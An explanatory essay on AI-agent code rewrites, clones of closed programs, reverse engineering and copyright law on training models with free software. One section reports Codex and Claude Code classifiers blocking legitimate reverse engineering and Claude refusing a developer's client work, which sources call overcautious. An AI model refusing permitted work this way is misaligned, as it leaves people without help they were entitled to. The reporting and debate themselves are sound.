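Engineers used to consider large rewrites reckless. In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). Two projects in 2026 give an idea of how far the cost has fallen. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a free program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the language Zig to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes moving the software that runs GitHub's coding agent from TypeScript to Rust.

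| Rewrite | Size | Time | Reported cost | Estimate without agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 535,496 lines of Zig | 11 days | About $165,000 at public prices for the model | Three engineers for about a year |
| GitHub's Copilot runtime | More than 800,000 lines of Rust | About 14.5 weeks | About $120,000 for the model, plus about three weeks of Toub's time | A whole team for a year or two |

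The estimates in the last column come from the engineers who led the work. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model that did the port. GitHub advertised its project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other languages.

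The savings were large, but not always tenfold. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, Bun's port would have cost $600,000 by hand, so the agents did it for a little over a quarter of the price. Assuming a team of five on the same pay, GitHub's work would have cost $1 million to $2 million, roughly 8 to 15 times the reported cost, leaving out the teammates' time. If Bun's $165,000 replaces the $60,000 in the medium-sized example, the total comes to $265,000 and the company still complies, but only just, and a modest fall in model prices would change that.

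Salaries understate the difference, however. Sumner's team could not have put off bug fixes and new features for a year to work on a port, so the realistic alternative was no port. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub drawing a similar conclusion: "agents made an entire category of project feasible." A company that would once have ruled out replacing a GPL component, whatever the salaries, may now consider it.

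Both teams had unusual advantages. They owned the code, knew it well, and could check the new version against thorough tests. Bun's tests make more than a million checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, they worked unchanged on the Rust version. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and two others looked for reasons it was wrong.

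Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig always runs the code inside a check called `assert`, but Rust removes the code inside `debug_assert!` from the version that users receive, so an update step inside the check stopped running in that version only. Engineer's Codex attributes such faults to agents' tendency to miss an old program's hidden behaviour, even though the program is a good specification for them.

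A company that wants to escape the GPL would have some of the same advantages, since it can download a free program's source and any public tests. But Sumner asked for a close, file-by-file translation, and the Bun team was free to translate its own code that way. In Stallman's view, a translated GPL program would stay under the GPL. To be safer, the company would need something closer to a clean-room version, written without following the original's structure. That would probably cost more than Bun's port did, so the company would have to accept either a higher R or a higher legal risk.

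### Companies that always took without giving back

One could reply that companies have always used free code without giving anything back. The licences often allow it, and some authors want it. *Defining the role of open source software in research reproducibility* (2022) recommends permissive licences for research software partly because they attract industry users who would avoid copyleft code.

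The reply answers most of these authors' complaint about fairness. They gave up any claim to a company's improvements when they chose the licence, so they can object only to the loss of credit. The reply is weaker for authors who chose the GPL. They allowed companies to alter their programs for use on company servers, but they chose the GPL to stop companies from selling closed programs based on their code. They can fairly object if a model gives companies a way around that restriction.

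The reply also omits a difference in consequences. A company that took free code and gave nothing back still depended on the project, so it had a reason to report bugs, and perhaps to send in its own changes so that it didn't have to add them again to every new version. Once the company has its own rewrite, most of those reasons are gone. Taking a copy also didn't cause the project to lose users, whereas a substitute can draw them away.

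The reply is right that copyleft achieved less sharing than its licences promised. Long before AI, developers often copied code without following its licence, and few projects sued. AI can therefore take away only the sharing that copyleft actually achieved, but some of that was valuable. OpenWrt, a free router system, exists because Linksys had used Linux and had to publish the code, although the company had no wish to start such a project.

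## The case that free software gains

Linksys published the code behind OpenWrt because a licence required it. Most closed vendors never had to publish anything, so free software authors who wanted a program like theirs wrote one themselves. People who welcome AI copying cite this history and argue that agents make writing such alternatives easy enough for volunteers, and that makers of closed software have more to lose from the practice than free projects do.

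### GNU, Samba and Wine

Several of the best-known free software projects imitate closed systems. GNU replaced the tools of Unix one by one. Samba, which Andrew Tridgell started in the early 1990s, lets other computers share files and printers with Windows machines. Its developers learned much of Microsoft's protocol by watching the network traffic between Windows machines. Wine, which dates from 1993, runs Windows programs on Linux by using its own code for tasks that Windows would normally handle, such as opening a file or drawing a button. Its developers turn away anyone who has read Windows source code.

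Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, cited GNU when he defended AI rewrites in March 2026. In his account, Stallman asked GNU's programmers to work from specifications and from running the Unix tools, without looking at the Unix code. Stallman also wanted each free tool to differ visibly from the original, for example by being faster or having more features. These differences improved the system and would have helped GNU's programmers in court. Sanfilippo guesses that many of them had seen Unix source code anyway. Linus Torvalds had studied the source code of Minix, a small Unix-like system with a restrictive licence, before writing Linux. Minix's author, Andrew Tanenbaum, attacked the design of Linux but didn't accuse Torvalds of copying.

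Sanfilippo concludes that people who supported GNU can't object to rewriting software as such now that a model does it faster. He argues that the rules should be the same whether or not we like the result.

The precedent fits clones best, because Samba and Wine are new code that behaves like a closed original. It helps less when someone ports a program by translating decompiled code, which Wine's rule is meant to prevent. When someone rewrites a free program, the precedent supports the method, but Hong, in *Is legal the same as legitimate*, considers GNU a counterexample because it turned closed software into free software. GNU offers no precedent for training a model on other people's code. Sanfilippo discusses training in a January post that Willison quotes, but he can speak only for himself. Asked about his own code in the training data, he says he feels "great to be part of that."

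### More from a volunteer's weekend

Wine took 15 years to reach version 1.0. If agents can shorten such projects, the people with the least time should benefit a great deal. Sanfilippo expects four hours of weekend work to produce ten times as much "in the right hands", and thinks one person could properly look after a library that hardly anyone maintains today. He also argues that small groups can now copy the software of large companies, which could always afford to copy other people's.

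One of his examples is device drivers, the programs that let an operating system control a printer or a graphics card. Some manufacturers supply only a compiled driver. An agent could take it apart and work out which commands the device accepts, and a volunteer could use this to write a free driver. This bears on Stallman's worry that a closed driver leaves people with less reason to write a free one, because a weaker reason may be enough if the work takes only a weekend.

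Armin Ronacher, the creator of the web framework Flask, had defended the new chardet a little earlier in *AI And The Ship of Theseus* (2026), which argues that a program written from scratch is a new program even if it behaves like the old one. He expects GPL programs to reappear under the MIT licence and abandoned closed programs to reappear as free software. He calls himself "a very biased person" on chardet because he had wanted it under another licence for years. He had also begun his own replacement for readline because of the GPL.

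Ronacher's argument covers both clones of closed programs and rewrites of free ones. It is most persuasive for abandoned programs, because their users have no alternative and a copy doesn't have to keep up with new releases. For GPL programs, it depends on his view that the GPL hinders sharing, a view that authors who chose the GPL don't accept. He also asks whether a lot of software will reappear as closed software, but doesn't answer.

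His own example suggests that companies object more to copying when their own software is copied. Vercel, a web company, used AI to reimplement Bash, the GNU command-line program, and was then visibly upset when another company did the same to its framework Next.js. *Is legal the same as legitimate* identifies that company as Cloudflare, which broke no terms because Next.js is under the MIT licence.

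Neither programmer says much about where future maintainers will come from. In *Personal computing*, Doctorow (2026) asks who will become a free software developer if people can fix everything by having a model write the code.

### Raymond and the end of secrecy

Eric S. Raymond helped found the Open Source Initiative in 1998 and has argued for decades that open development produces better programs. In October 2026 he said that "the end of software secrecy is almost upon us". *Quote of the day by software pioneer Eric S. Raymond* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents this remark as a claim of victory for the open source movement.

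A vendor who ships only compiled code is protected by the work it takes to understand that code. Popular AI notes that this work used to make most attempts impractical, but agents have reduced it. A free project loses no such protection because it already publishes its source code.

AI agents could help free software projects read closed file formats. Suppose a closed drawing program saves its files in an undocumented format. A volunteer who wants to read them changes one setting, such as line width, saves the file again, looks for the bytes that changed, and then does the same for the next setting. An agent can repeat this hundreds of times overnight, or read the part of the compiled program that writes the file. Once someone has written down the format, every free drawing program can use the description. Samba's developers valued this kind of knowledge enough to spend years working out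 details that Microsoft kept to itself, and they got access to the documentation only after Microsoft lost a European competition case in 2007.

Secrecy matters most for ports and clones of closed programs, and doesn't affect rewrites of free programs, whose code was never secret. Those rewrites depend on how much work they take, and the agents that reveal how closed programs work also reduce that work. Raymond's claim is also about what people can find out, while free software requires permission too. Someone who reconstructs Photoshop's source code understands Photoshop better but can't release the code under the GPL.

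Mandel, Grimmelmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* that the law has relied on the difficulty of reverse engineering to separate permissible study from impermissible copying, and that this no longer works. If lawmakers responded with stricter rules, those rules could harm projects like Samba as well as people who copy for profit.

### Moody's prediction

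Glyn Moody writes for Walled Culture, a site critical of copyright. In March 2026, after the chardet rewrite, he predicted that people would use the same method to make new versions of closed programs. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) presents ArtCraft as proof of that prediction. Moody concludes that copyright protection for commercial software is now effectively moot. He also thinks copyright no longer helps open source projects prevent relicensing, so his argument covers both clones of closed programs and AI rewrites of open source code.

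Moody was right early on that clean-room copies are getting cheaper, but he probably overstates the savings. He says the cost has fallen by "many orders of magnitude", while agents made the rewrites of Bun and GitHub's Copilot runtime roughly 4 to 15 times cheaper, and those teams owned the code. He also writes that "in many ways, the details don't matter", since ArtCraft shows that AI can reproduce much of a leading program. That is fair if the question is whether such copying is possible. But the details matter a lot to a photographer who needs to open a particular file, and free software gains little from a clone that nobody can work with.

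### Taking code from a permissive clone

Even an unfinished clone can be useful to other free projects. ArtCraft's licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, allow its code to be used in a program under version 3 of the GPL, which is GIMP's licence. GIMP could therefore adopt PhotoCraft's code for reading Photoshop files. ArtCraft has less freedom to use GIMP's code, because it would have to put the resulting program under the GPL and could no longer offer it for closed products.

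Using PhotoCraft's code in GIMP would take some work. GIMP is written mostly in C and PhotoCraft in Rust, so GIMP's developers would have to connect the two languages or translate the part they want. They would also have to accept and maintain AI-written code. Test files or a description of the format would be easier to reuse.

Ernie Smith, who writes the newsletter Tedium, welcomed ArtCraft partly for this reason. He described the project as "fighting AI slop with AI slop", but he thinks its techniques will inspire free projects that rely more on craft, and may help other new design programs for Linux develop faster. He could also imagine using it to open old files that otherwise require an Adobe subscription. That would be useful even if ArtCraft never became good enough for professionals.

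A clone may also bring in people GIMP never attracted. Rao (2026), in *AI is fomenting an open-source retaliation*, points out that many free alternatives to Adobe's programs take time to learn because their layouts and workflows differ from Adobe's. ArtCraft copies the layout Adobe's customers know.

This case depends on the clone being free. It doesn't apply to a closed product that a model writes from scratch, and it applies only weakly to a permissive rewrite of a GPL program, because free projects already had the original code. Companies can also use code from free clones. The MIT licence, for example, would let Adobe use anything in PhotoCraft.

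### Do both sides gain equally?

Sanfilippo thinks the balance of power has shifted towards small groups. But companies also have agents, and can pay for more of them. The Bun and GitHub rewrites each used more than $100,000 worth of model time, which few volunteers could afford. Hong thinks permissive sharing already favours whoever has more capital and engineers, and that cheap rewriting gives them more code to use.

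But a free program can gain even if its closed rival gains more. Suppose people need 1,000 features from a drawing program. The closed program has them all and the free one has 400. The table shows, with invented numbers, how long the free program would take to catch up if people's needs stay the same and if they grow by 100 features a year.

| Features the free program adds each year | Needs stay the same | Needs grow by 100 a year |
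|---|---|---|
| 20, without agents | 30 years | Never |
| 60, with a few agents | 10 years | Never |
| 200, with many agents | 3 years | 6 years |

If users' needs stay the same, the company's extra agents hardly matter, because its customers already have what they want. Even a threefold increase in speed lets the free project catch up in 10 years instead of 30. If needs grow, money matters much more, and a project that can afford only a few agents falls further behind every year despite working three times as fast. Companies can cause some of this growth by adding features that people come to expect.

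The optimists' case is therefore stronger for mature kinds of software. A word processor from ten years ago probably does almost everything that someone writing letters needs. Photo editing is harder to judge because many people now expect it to include AI features.

Free programs are also easier to copy than closed ones, because their source code is public. A volunteer who wants to imitate a closed program has to study it from the outside or start from compiled code.

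### Programs that run on the vendor's servers

The free tool Reverse Engineer Anything (REA) connects coding agents to programs such as Ghidra. According to Walled Culture, it can inspect compiled programs, apps built with web technology, and websites. These all run at least partly on the user's computer, but some code never leaves the vendor's server. For example, if a photo editor sends a picture to the server and gets back the outline of a person, an agent can see the picture and the outline but not the code that found the outline.

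A volunteer can still write a feature that does the same job, as Samba's developers did by watching network traffic. But if the feature depends on a large AI model, the volunteer needs a comparable model and the computers to run it. Vendors who fear for their secrets also have good reason to move more programs to servers. Raymond could then be right about the software people install, while the most valuable code could end up on servers where outsiders can't examine it. The AGPL addresses this problem for free programs, but it can't make a closed vendor publish its code.

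### Limits in Claude Code and Codex

Companies own most of the agents and can restrict how people use them. REA had become very popular, with more than 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026). People used it to put new software on smart televisions and to revive gadgets whose makers had abandoned them. In the autumn of 2026, many of these users ran into restrictions in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and in OpenAI's, Codex.

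The consequences were worse on Codex, where some people lost their accounts. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first such report to 12 October, from a user with a four-year-old account. On 23 October, another user, who had worked on Samsung televisions, reported a ban that had cost about $500 and said the work had never involved exploiting security holes.

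On 26 October the OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni replied that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that OpenAI does not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was coming. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) also quotes this reply. The reply was a post by one employee, and OpenAI didn't say how many accounts it had restricted or whether it would restore them. The problem had not gone away by 2 November, when a developer reported a "Cyber Abuse" warning after using Codex to check the security of their own code.

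Claude Code users ran into two restrictions, and Anthropic confirmed only the one on games. On 30 October, Addy Osmani of Anthropic wrote that the company had added two sentences to the instructions Claude Code gives Opus 5.5 (statement reproduced in Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update*). The sentences steer the model away from recreating "someone else's specific game", because using Claude to infringe intellectual property is against Anthropic's policy. Claude Code should still make original games and new games in an existing genre, and Osmani invited people to report mistaken refusals.

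Small developers can benefit from such a rule. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* mentions scammers who threatened to turn a developer's demo into a complete game before the developer could finish the original. But the rule also affected people who thought they had every right to their work. Constantin's *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (2026) describes a developer who makes digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. Claude began refusing only after the developer asked it whether the new rule affected the projects. Another user replied that unless the clients held the rights, the developer's work was no different from any other unofficial port.

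The other complaint was that Claude Code refused to decompile programs. Anthropic hasn't announced a rule against reverse engineering, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*, found no formal ban at either company. But Anthropic's newer models run with classifiers, which are automatic filters that flag risky requests. Searching compiled programs for security holes is one of the tasks that trigger them, and Claude Code then passes the request to an older model. Cornelißen points out that a classifier can detect the task but not whether the user owns the device.

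Koebler concludes that big AI companies are protecting other big companies. He finds it hypocritical that AI companies copied the whole internet to train their models and now stop people from altering gadgets they own. There is little evidence for this motive. Matt Brown, a security researcher, said that every block he had seen on reverse engineering fell into the "cyber" category, and he thinks the companies are being overcautious because they are under pressure not to help criminals. Brown's account fits Anthropic's documentation and Gogineni's reply. Only the game rule openly protects other companies' intellectual property.

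Whatever the motive, the filters are likely to hinder free software more than closed software. A volunteer writing a driver may have to analyse a compiled one, which is the kind of work that triggers the filters, while a company replacing a GPL library can work from public source code and should rarely trigger them. Clones made by watching a program run, as ArtCraft says its programs were, seem to be unaffected so far, because the rule that Anthropic confirmed covers only games. But Anthropic changed what people could do with Opus 5.5 by adding two sentences, and it could restrict the cloning of other software, such as photo editors, in the same way.

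### Models that anyone can download

The usual reply is that free software doesn't have to depend on these companies. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers it learned in training. People who run it on their own computers don't need an account, and the developer can't change their copy. Moody expects restrictions to drive people to such models, especially Chinese ones, and thinks they would lose little capability by switching.

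Some people already use these models for reverse engineering. Brown is buying hardware to run models himself. Using one of them, GLM 5.3, he found that the gas monitor on his propane tank accepts hidden Bluetooth commands. In *LLM assisted reverse engineering*, ioma8 (2026), a hobbyist with 20 years of experience, reports mostly using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek because it is fast and cheap.

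But running a strong model at home is expensive. In the spring of 2026 Sanfilippo wrote a program to do this, and reported on antirez that a model close to the best could run on a computer with 96 or 128 gigabytes of memory, several times what an ordinary laptop has. He also called local models "token-poor", meaning that they produce text so slowly that every word counts. This is a serious drawback for an agent that has to try things repeatedly. And he built the program in a week only because he had help from GPT 5.5, a closed model.

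Being somewhat behind can also matter more than Moody suggests. GPT-6 Astra far outscored the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's reverse-engineering benchmark, so a project limited to last year's abilities may find some programs still too hard. Open-weight models also come mostly from companies, which can stop publishing new ones. Existing copies would keep working but fall behind.

Downloadable models also don't close the gap in money, since a company can run a hundred copies where a volunteer runs one. They do give the volunteer an assistant that nobody can withdraw, provided the volunteer can afford the computer and knows how to set it up. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, argues that the open source movement set out to free computer users but ended up freeing developers, and that the open-weight AI movement has yet to decide whom it wants to free. A programmer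 with a powerful computer could use such a model to improve GIMP for everyone who uses it, but someone who only wants to stop their own television from showing advertisements would still need a programmer's help.

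## Whether a free software licence binds those who train on the code

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model receives a copy of its weights, the numbers set during training. The GPL places obligations on the company for publishing those weights only if the law treats them as a copy of the GPL code in the training data. In that case, the company has distributed GPL software and must supply source code.

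A licence is a permission, so its terms matter only if training needs permission. If it does, the licence may already grant it, but its conditions, such as keeping notices or using the same licence, may or may not apply to the model's weights or answers. Code authors who want reciprocity from model makers have to show both that training needs permission and that the conditions apply to the weights or answers.

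### Copies and exceptions

A company that trains a model downloads source files, discards duplicates, stores the rest and feeds them through the network. This involves making copies, which copyright restricts. The U.S. Copyright Office took this view in its 2025 report on AI training. Model makers mostly argue that an exception covers the copying.

A copyright exception lets people copy without the owner's permission. A reviewer may quote a few lines of a novel even if the publisher has printed a ban on quotation at the front. Similarly, a company whose training falls under an exception can ignore the conditions of the MIT licence or the GPL.

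### The EU exception and its opt-out

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which means analysing them automatically to find patterns. They may keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires. The article expressly covers computer programs, unlike the directive's separate exception for research organisations.

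The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to respect the opt-outs the directive allows, which implies that this exception applies to training. A rights holder can opt out by expressly reserving the right to mine a work. For material on the internet, the reservation should be machine-readable. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg held that a photo agency's plain-language ban on automated copying had not worked as an opt-out in 2021, because software at the time couldn't reliably interpret it.

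Neither the MIT licence nor the GPL contains such a reservation. Both grant permission, so it would be odd to read them as refusals. A project that wants to opt out has to add a separate signal, for example in the file that lists what web crawlers may collect. But anyone may republish free software, and a copy on another site may have no signal.

If an opt-out from the copyright exception is effective, a company that wants to train on free code has to rely on the licence instead, which may still allow the training.

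### Fair use in the US courts

United States copyright law has no specific exception for data mining, so model makers there rely on fair use. A judge deciding whether a use is fair weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. A transformative purpose, meaning one that differs from the original's, favours the copier.

The main rulings concern books and legal summaries:

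| Case | What the company trained | Ruling on training | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | A general language model, on books | Fair use | $1.5 billion settlement, approved July 2026 |
| Kadrey v. Meta | A general language model, on books | Fair use, for lack of evidence of market harm | Authors asked in June 2026 for leave to appeal |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | A legal search engine, on Westlaw's summaries | Not fair use | Appeals court upheld the ruling in September 2026 |
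| In re OpenAI | General language models, on books and news | None yet | Written arguments complete in November 2026 |

*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) treats the two rulings on books as applications of an old principle. Courts have long allowed copying that doesn't deliver the author's expression to a new audience, unless it significantly harms the market. For example, they allowed Google to scan whole libraries to make them searchable. Sag, a law professor, filed the brief in the OpenAI case in support of neither side.

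In Bartz, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training was fair use but that its permanent library of pirated books was not. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlement, which paid for the pirated books and set no precedent on training. Free software authors can hardly make the same piracy claim, because they invite everyone to download their code. The settlement also covered only books with a registered copyright. US authors generally have to register a work before they can sue over it, and many free software projects have never registered their code.

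The authors who lost to Meta want a higher court to review that decision, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). The next important decision is likely to come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is handling the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals on 6 November. By late November the two sides had finished their written arguments, but the judge had not yet scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

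### Ross and training to build a competitor

Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, shows short summaries called headnotes above each court opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from the opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and several passages graded from great to irrelevant. They took the wording of thousands of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 of the headnotes.

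The Third Circuit appeals court agreed on 29 September 2026, in the first US appellate ruling on AI training. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, stressed that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Ross had advertised against Westlaw by name, and some law firms had switched.

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) follows the court's reasoning on each fair use factor. Ross's customers never saw a headnote, but the court looked at the purpose of the training and found that both companies were helping people find relevant law. Ross also relied on older software cases, which allowed copying code when that was necessary to reach its unprotected functions. The court answered that Ross could have written its questions from ten million free opinions and had chosen the headnotes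 because they were quicker to use.

Parts of this reasoning would help free software authors. A company that trains on GPL code will struggle to prove that it had to. In 2023, for example, the research project BigCode trained its StarCoder model on permissively licensed code and let authors withdraw theirs. The ruling may also help authors protect short passages of code. Under the merger doctrine, nobody can own the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied this doctrine when it protected the headnotes. If other judges apply the doctrine as narrowly, more small functions will qualify for protection.

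But Ross both did the training and sold the rival product. With free software, one company usually does the training and another sells the product. Anthropic trained Claude but doesn't sell a photo editor, and ArtCraft, which publishes one, didn't train Claude. GIMP's developers would find it hard to argue that either company is in Ross's position. A closer match would be a company that trained its own model on Krita's code to sell a closed painting program.

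The purposes also differ, since GIMP's source code exists to edit pictures and a company trains a model on it to write software of every kind. That looks more transformative than what Ross did. Model makers have a weaker argument when the original is a library, because programmers may ask the model for a function so that they don't have to use the library.

The Third Circuit's decision doesn't bind the courts hearing the OpenAI and Meta cases. Montgomery-Reeves also pointed out that Ross's system wrote nothing of its own. Even so, lawyers expect others to test how widely the reasoning applies, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Mills takes the ruling to mean that training can't be fair use where a market for training licences exists or is emerging. That reading seems too broad, because according to Brinsa the court found market harm in Ross's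 attempt to replace Westlaw.

### Market dilution

Market harm is the factor most likely to decide a case about code. The simplest form is a model that reproduces the original work for its users. In Kadrey, Meta's model would reproduce no more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books, even when experts tried to make it produce more. Authors may also argue that they lost licence fees for training. The judges in Bartz and Kadrey both rejected this argument, partly because it is circular. An author is owed a fee only if the use needs permission, which is what the court has to decide.

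Market dilution is a newer theory. A model trained on novels can produce any number of new ones that together compete for the same readers and leave human novelists with less, even if none copies a sentence. In Kadrey, Judge Vince Chhabria thought this argument would often defeat fair use. Meta won because the plaintiffs offered no evidence of market harm, as PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) also records. Two days earlier, Alsup had dismissed the same idea in Bartz, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competition.

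The Copyright Office accepted the market dilution argument in its report of May 2025, a month before either ruling. It called the subject "uncharted territory" but reasoned that the statute refers to any effect on a work's potential market. It also thought that companies go beyond fair use when they train commercially on vast amounts of protected work to produce material that competes with it, especially if they obtained the work illegally. Courts can consider the report but don't have to follow it.

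Opponents of the dilution argument have since become better organised. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that several briefs in the OpenAI case attack dilution, and that OpenAI quotes the US government's brief, among others, in its defence. Sag argues that dilution is a speculative harm to authors as a group, and that individual rights are a poor remedy for it. But Sag accepts that substitution looser than direct copying could count in appropriate circumstances.

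For free software, dilution would make displacement legally relevant. If thousands of programmers each ask a model for a small function to read dates instead of using a free library, the library loses users even if none of the results resembles its code. Under the traditional approach, the library's author has no complaint about this loss, but under a broad version of dilution it counts against the company that trained the model.

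Dilution is likely to be a weaker argument for programmers than for novelists. People read a novel largely for its expression, but they use a date library because it reads dates correctly, and copyright doesn't protect that function. A court could accept dilution for novels and still rule that the library's author has no claim over users who left for the same function elsewhere. The argument would be stronger if programmers could show that users valued something protectable, such as the artwork or the documentation.

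### Proving harm to software that costs nothing

Even a program that anyone can have for free can have a market to damage, because some free software projects also sell licences. A company may offer its library under the GPL and charge customers who want to use it in closed products. If ten customers pay $5,000 a year each and four leave because a model has written a replacement, the company loses $20,000 a year. A judge would recognise that as a lost sale, but the company would still have to show that training on protected code caused it.

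Volunteers have nothing comparable to count. Their best authority is *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a case about model-railway software that also made free licences enforceable through copyright. Robert Jacobsen gave his software away, and the lower court had doubted that a breach of the licence did the kind of harm copyright is meant to prevent. In 2008 the Federal Circuit disagreed, finding that people who share their work under public licences gain "substantial benefits, including economic benefits", such as a larger share of users, a better reputation and improvements contributed by strangers. Opponents of AI copying argue that it causes the loss of very similar benefits.

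*Jacobsen* wasn't about fair use, so it doesn't establish that losing such benefits counts as market harm. It should still help that argument, because the fair use statute refers to the effect on a work's "value" as well as on its market. However, when the case returned to the lower court, the judge refused an injunction in 2009 because Jacobsen had not produced evidence of specific harm. The parties settled the following year.

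A volunteer project would therefore need records so it could compare its downloads, bug reports, donations and new contributors before and after a substitute appeared, and against similar projects that had no such rival. A survey of people who left would be better, since only they can say what they use now. Most free projects collect few of these figures, some deliberately, to protect users' privacy.

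The project would also have to link the harm to the training. Leaving out one project's code would probably make little difference to a large model. The Supreme Court's test from *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, a 1994 case about a song parody, eases this problem because courts applying it consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. Krita's developers could then ask how good the models would be without any free code. Only the model makers could test this properly, and a court might have to order them to disclose what they know.

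### Permission under MIT and the GPL

If a court decides that training isn't fair use, a company that trained on the code can still rely on the licence. The MIT licence lets anyone "deal in the Software without restriction", which is broad enough to cover training. Its one condition is keeping the copyright and permission notices, and a company meets that condition inside its own systems if it leaves the notices in the files.

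GPL version 3 explicitly allows people to make and run copies that they do not convey, meaning pass on to others, "without conditions so long as your license otherwise remains in force". Version 2 is less explicit about such copies. It covers copying, distribution and modification, and puts other activities outside its scope, but its main duties begin only with distribution.

This has an awkward result for anyone who hopes that copyleft will stop training. A company that downloads GPL version 3 code, trains a model in its own data centre and passes nothing on has the authors' permission. The conditions can apply only to what leaves the building:

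| What the company does | MIT | GPL |
|---|---|---|
| Copies code for training in-house | Keep the notices | Allowed; no duty to share |
| Publishes the training data | Include the notices | Pass the code on under the GPL, with notices |
| Publishes weights that contain protected code | Include the notices | Use the GPL and supply source |
| Sends a customer an answer that contains protected code | Include the notices if the portion is substantial | Use the GPL and supply source |

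Published training data is the simplest case because it contains the original files, but compliance is poor even there. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined datasets and models that their publishers had labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, all permissive licences. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models included both the full licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications built on them. Of the models trained on datasets with a proper notice, 27.59% kept that notice.

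These figures measure how often notices are missing, but they do not establish how often anyone infringed, because a missing notice matters legally only if the publisher needed the licence. A publisher could include the notices with the model. The MIT text is about 1,000 characters long, so the notices for a million projects would fill roughly one gigabyte, much less than the weights of a large model. Attaching the right notice to each answer is harder, because a model's output does not normally show where the code came from.

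### Whether weights are a derivative work

Some free software authors argue that a model trained on GPL code is a derivative work. The wording of GPL version 2 offers some support for this, since its conditions extend to any distributed work that "contains or is derived from the Program". A model's weights are derived from the training data in the ordinary sense of the word, because a company calculates them from that data.

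The licence, however, defines a work based on the program by reference to copyright law. Under that law, a derivative work has to include some of the original's protected expression, so a causal link isn't enough. Someone who counts how often each word appears in a novel has derived a table from it, but the table contains none of the novelist's sentences and the novelist doesn't own it. On this view, most of a model is closer to that table than to a derivative work.

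The theory would also restrict open-weight models more than closed ones, which many of its supporters would not want. The Free Software Foundation holds that nobody can distribute a program that combines code under GPL version 2 alone with code under version 3 or Apache 2.0, because the terms conflict. If weights were a derivative of everything in the training data, a company that had trained on all three could not lawfully publish them under any licence. A company that kept its weights on its own servers could carry on, because it would distribute nothing. A small project could avoid the conflict by training only on code with compatible terms.

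The theory is much stronger for code that a model has memorised. In 2024 a programmer demonstrated this in a post on a forum of the Open Source Initiative, which was then drafting a definition of open-source AI. *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model* introduced a model with five million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. Its only purpose was to reproduce the source code of Linux 1.0, released in 1994 under the GPL. The programmer published the model under the MIT licence and pointed out that it met every requirement of the draft definition. If training removed the GPL, anyone could relicense Linux by passing it through a model.

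Few people would accept that result, and the demonstration is a good reason to reject the idea that weights can never be a copy. But it is a poor guide to ordinary models. Linux 1.0 has about 176,000 lines, so the toy model had roughly 28 parameters for each line. A hypothetical model with 30 billion parameters, trained on a trillion lines of code, would have one parameter for every 33 lines and couldn't store them all. It could store some, particularly those that appear in many projects, and the legal question has to be about those.

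Two European courts took this approach to memorisation in November 2025 and reached different results. In Munich, GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court ruled that the model therefore contained copies of them, and that the mining exception didn't apply because storing a text goes beyond analysing it. It held OpenAI, not the people who typed the prompts, responsible for the output. OpenAI could still appeal.

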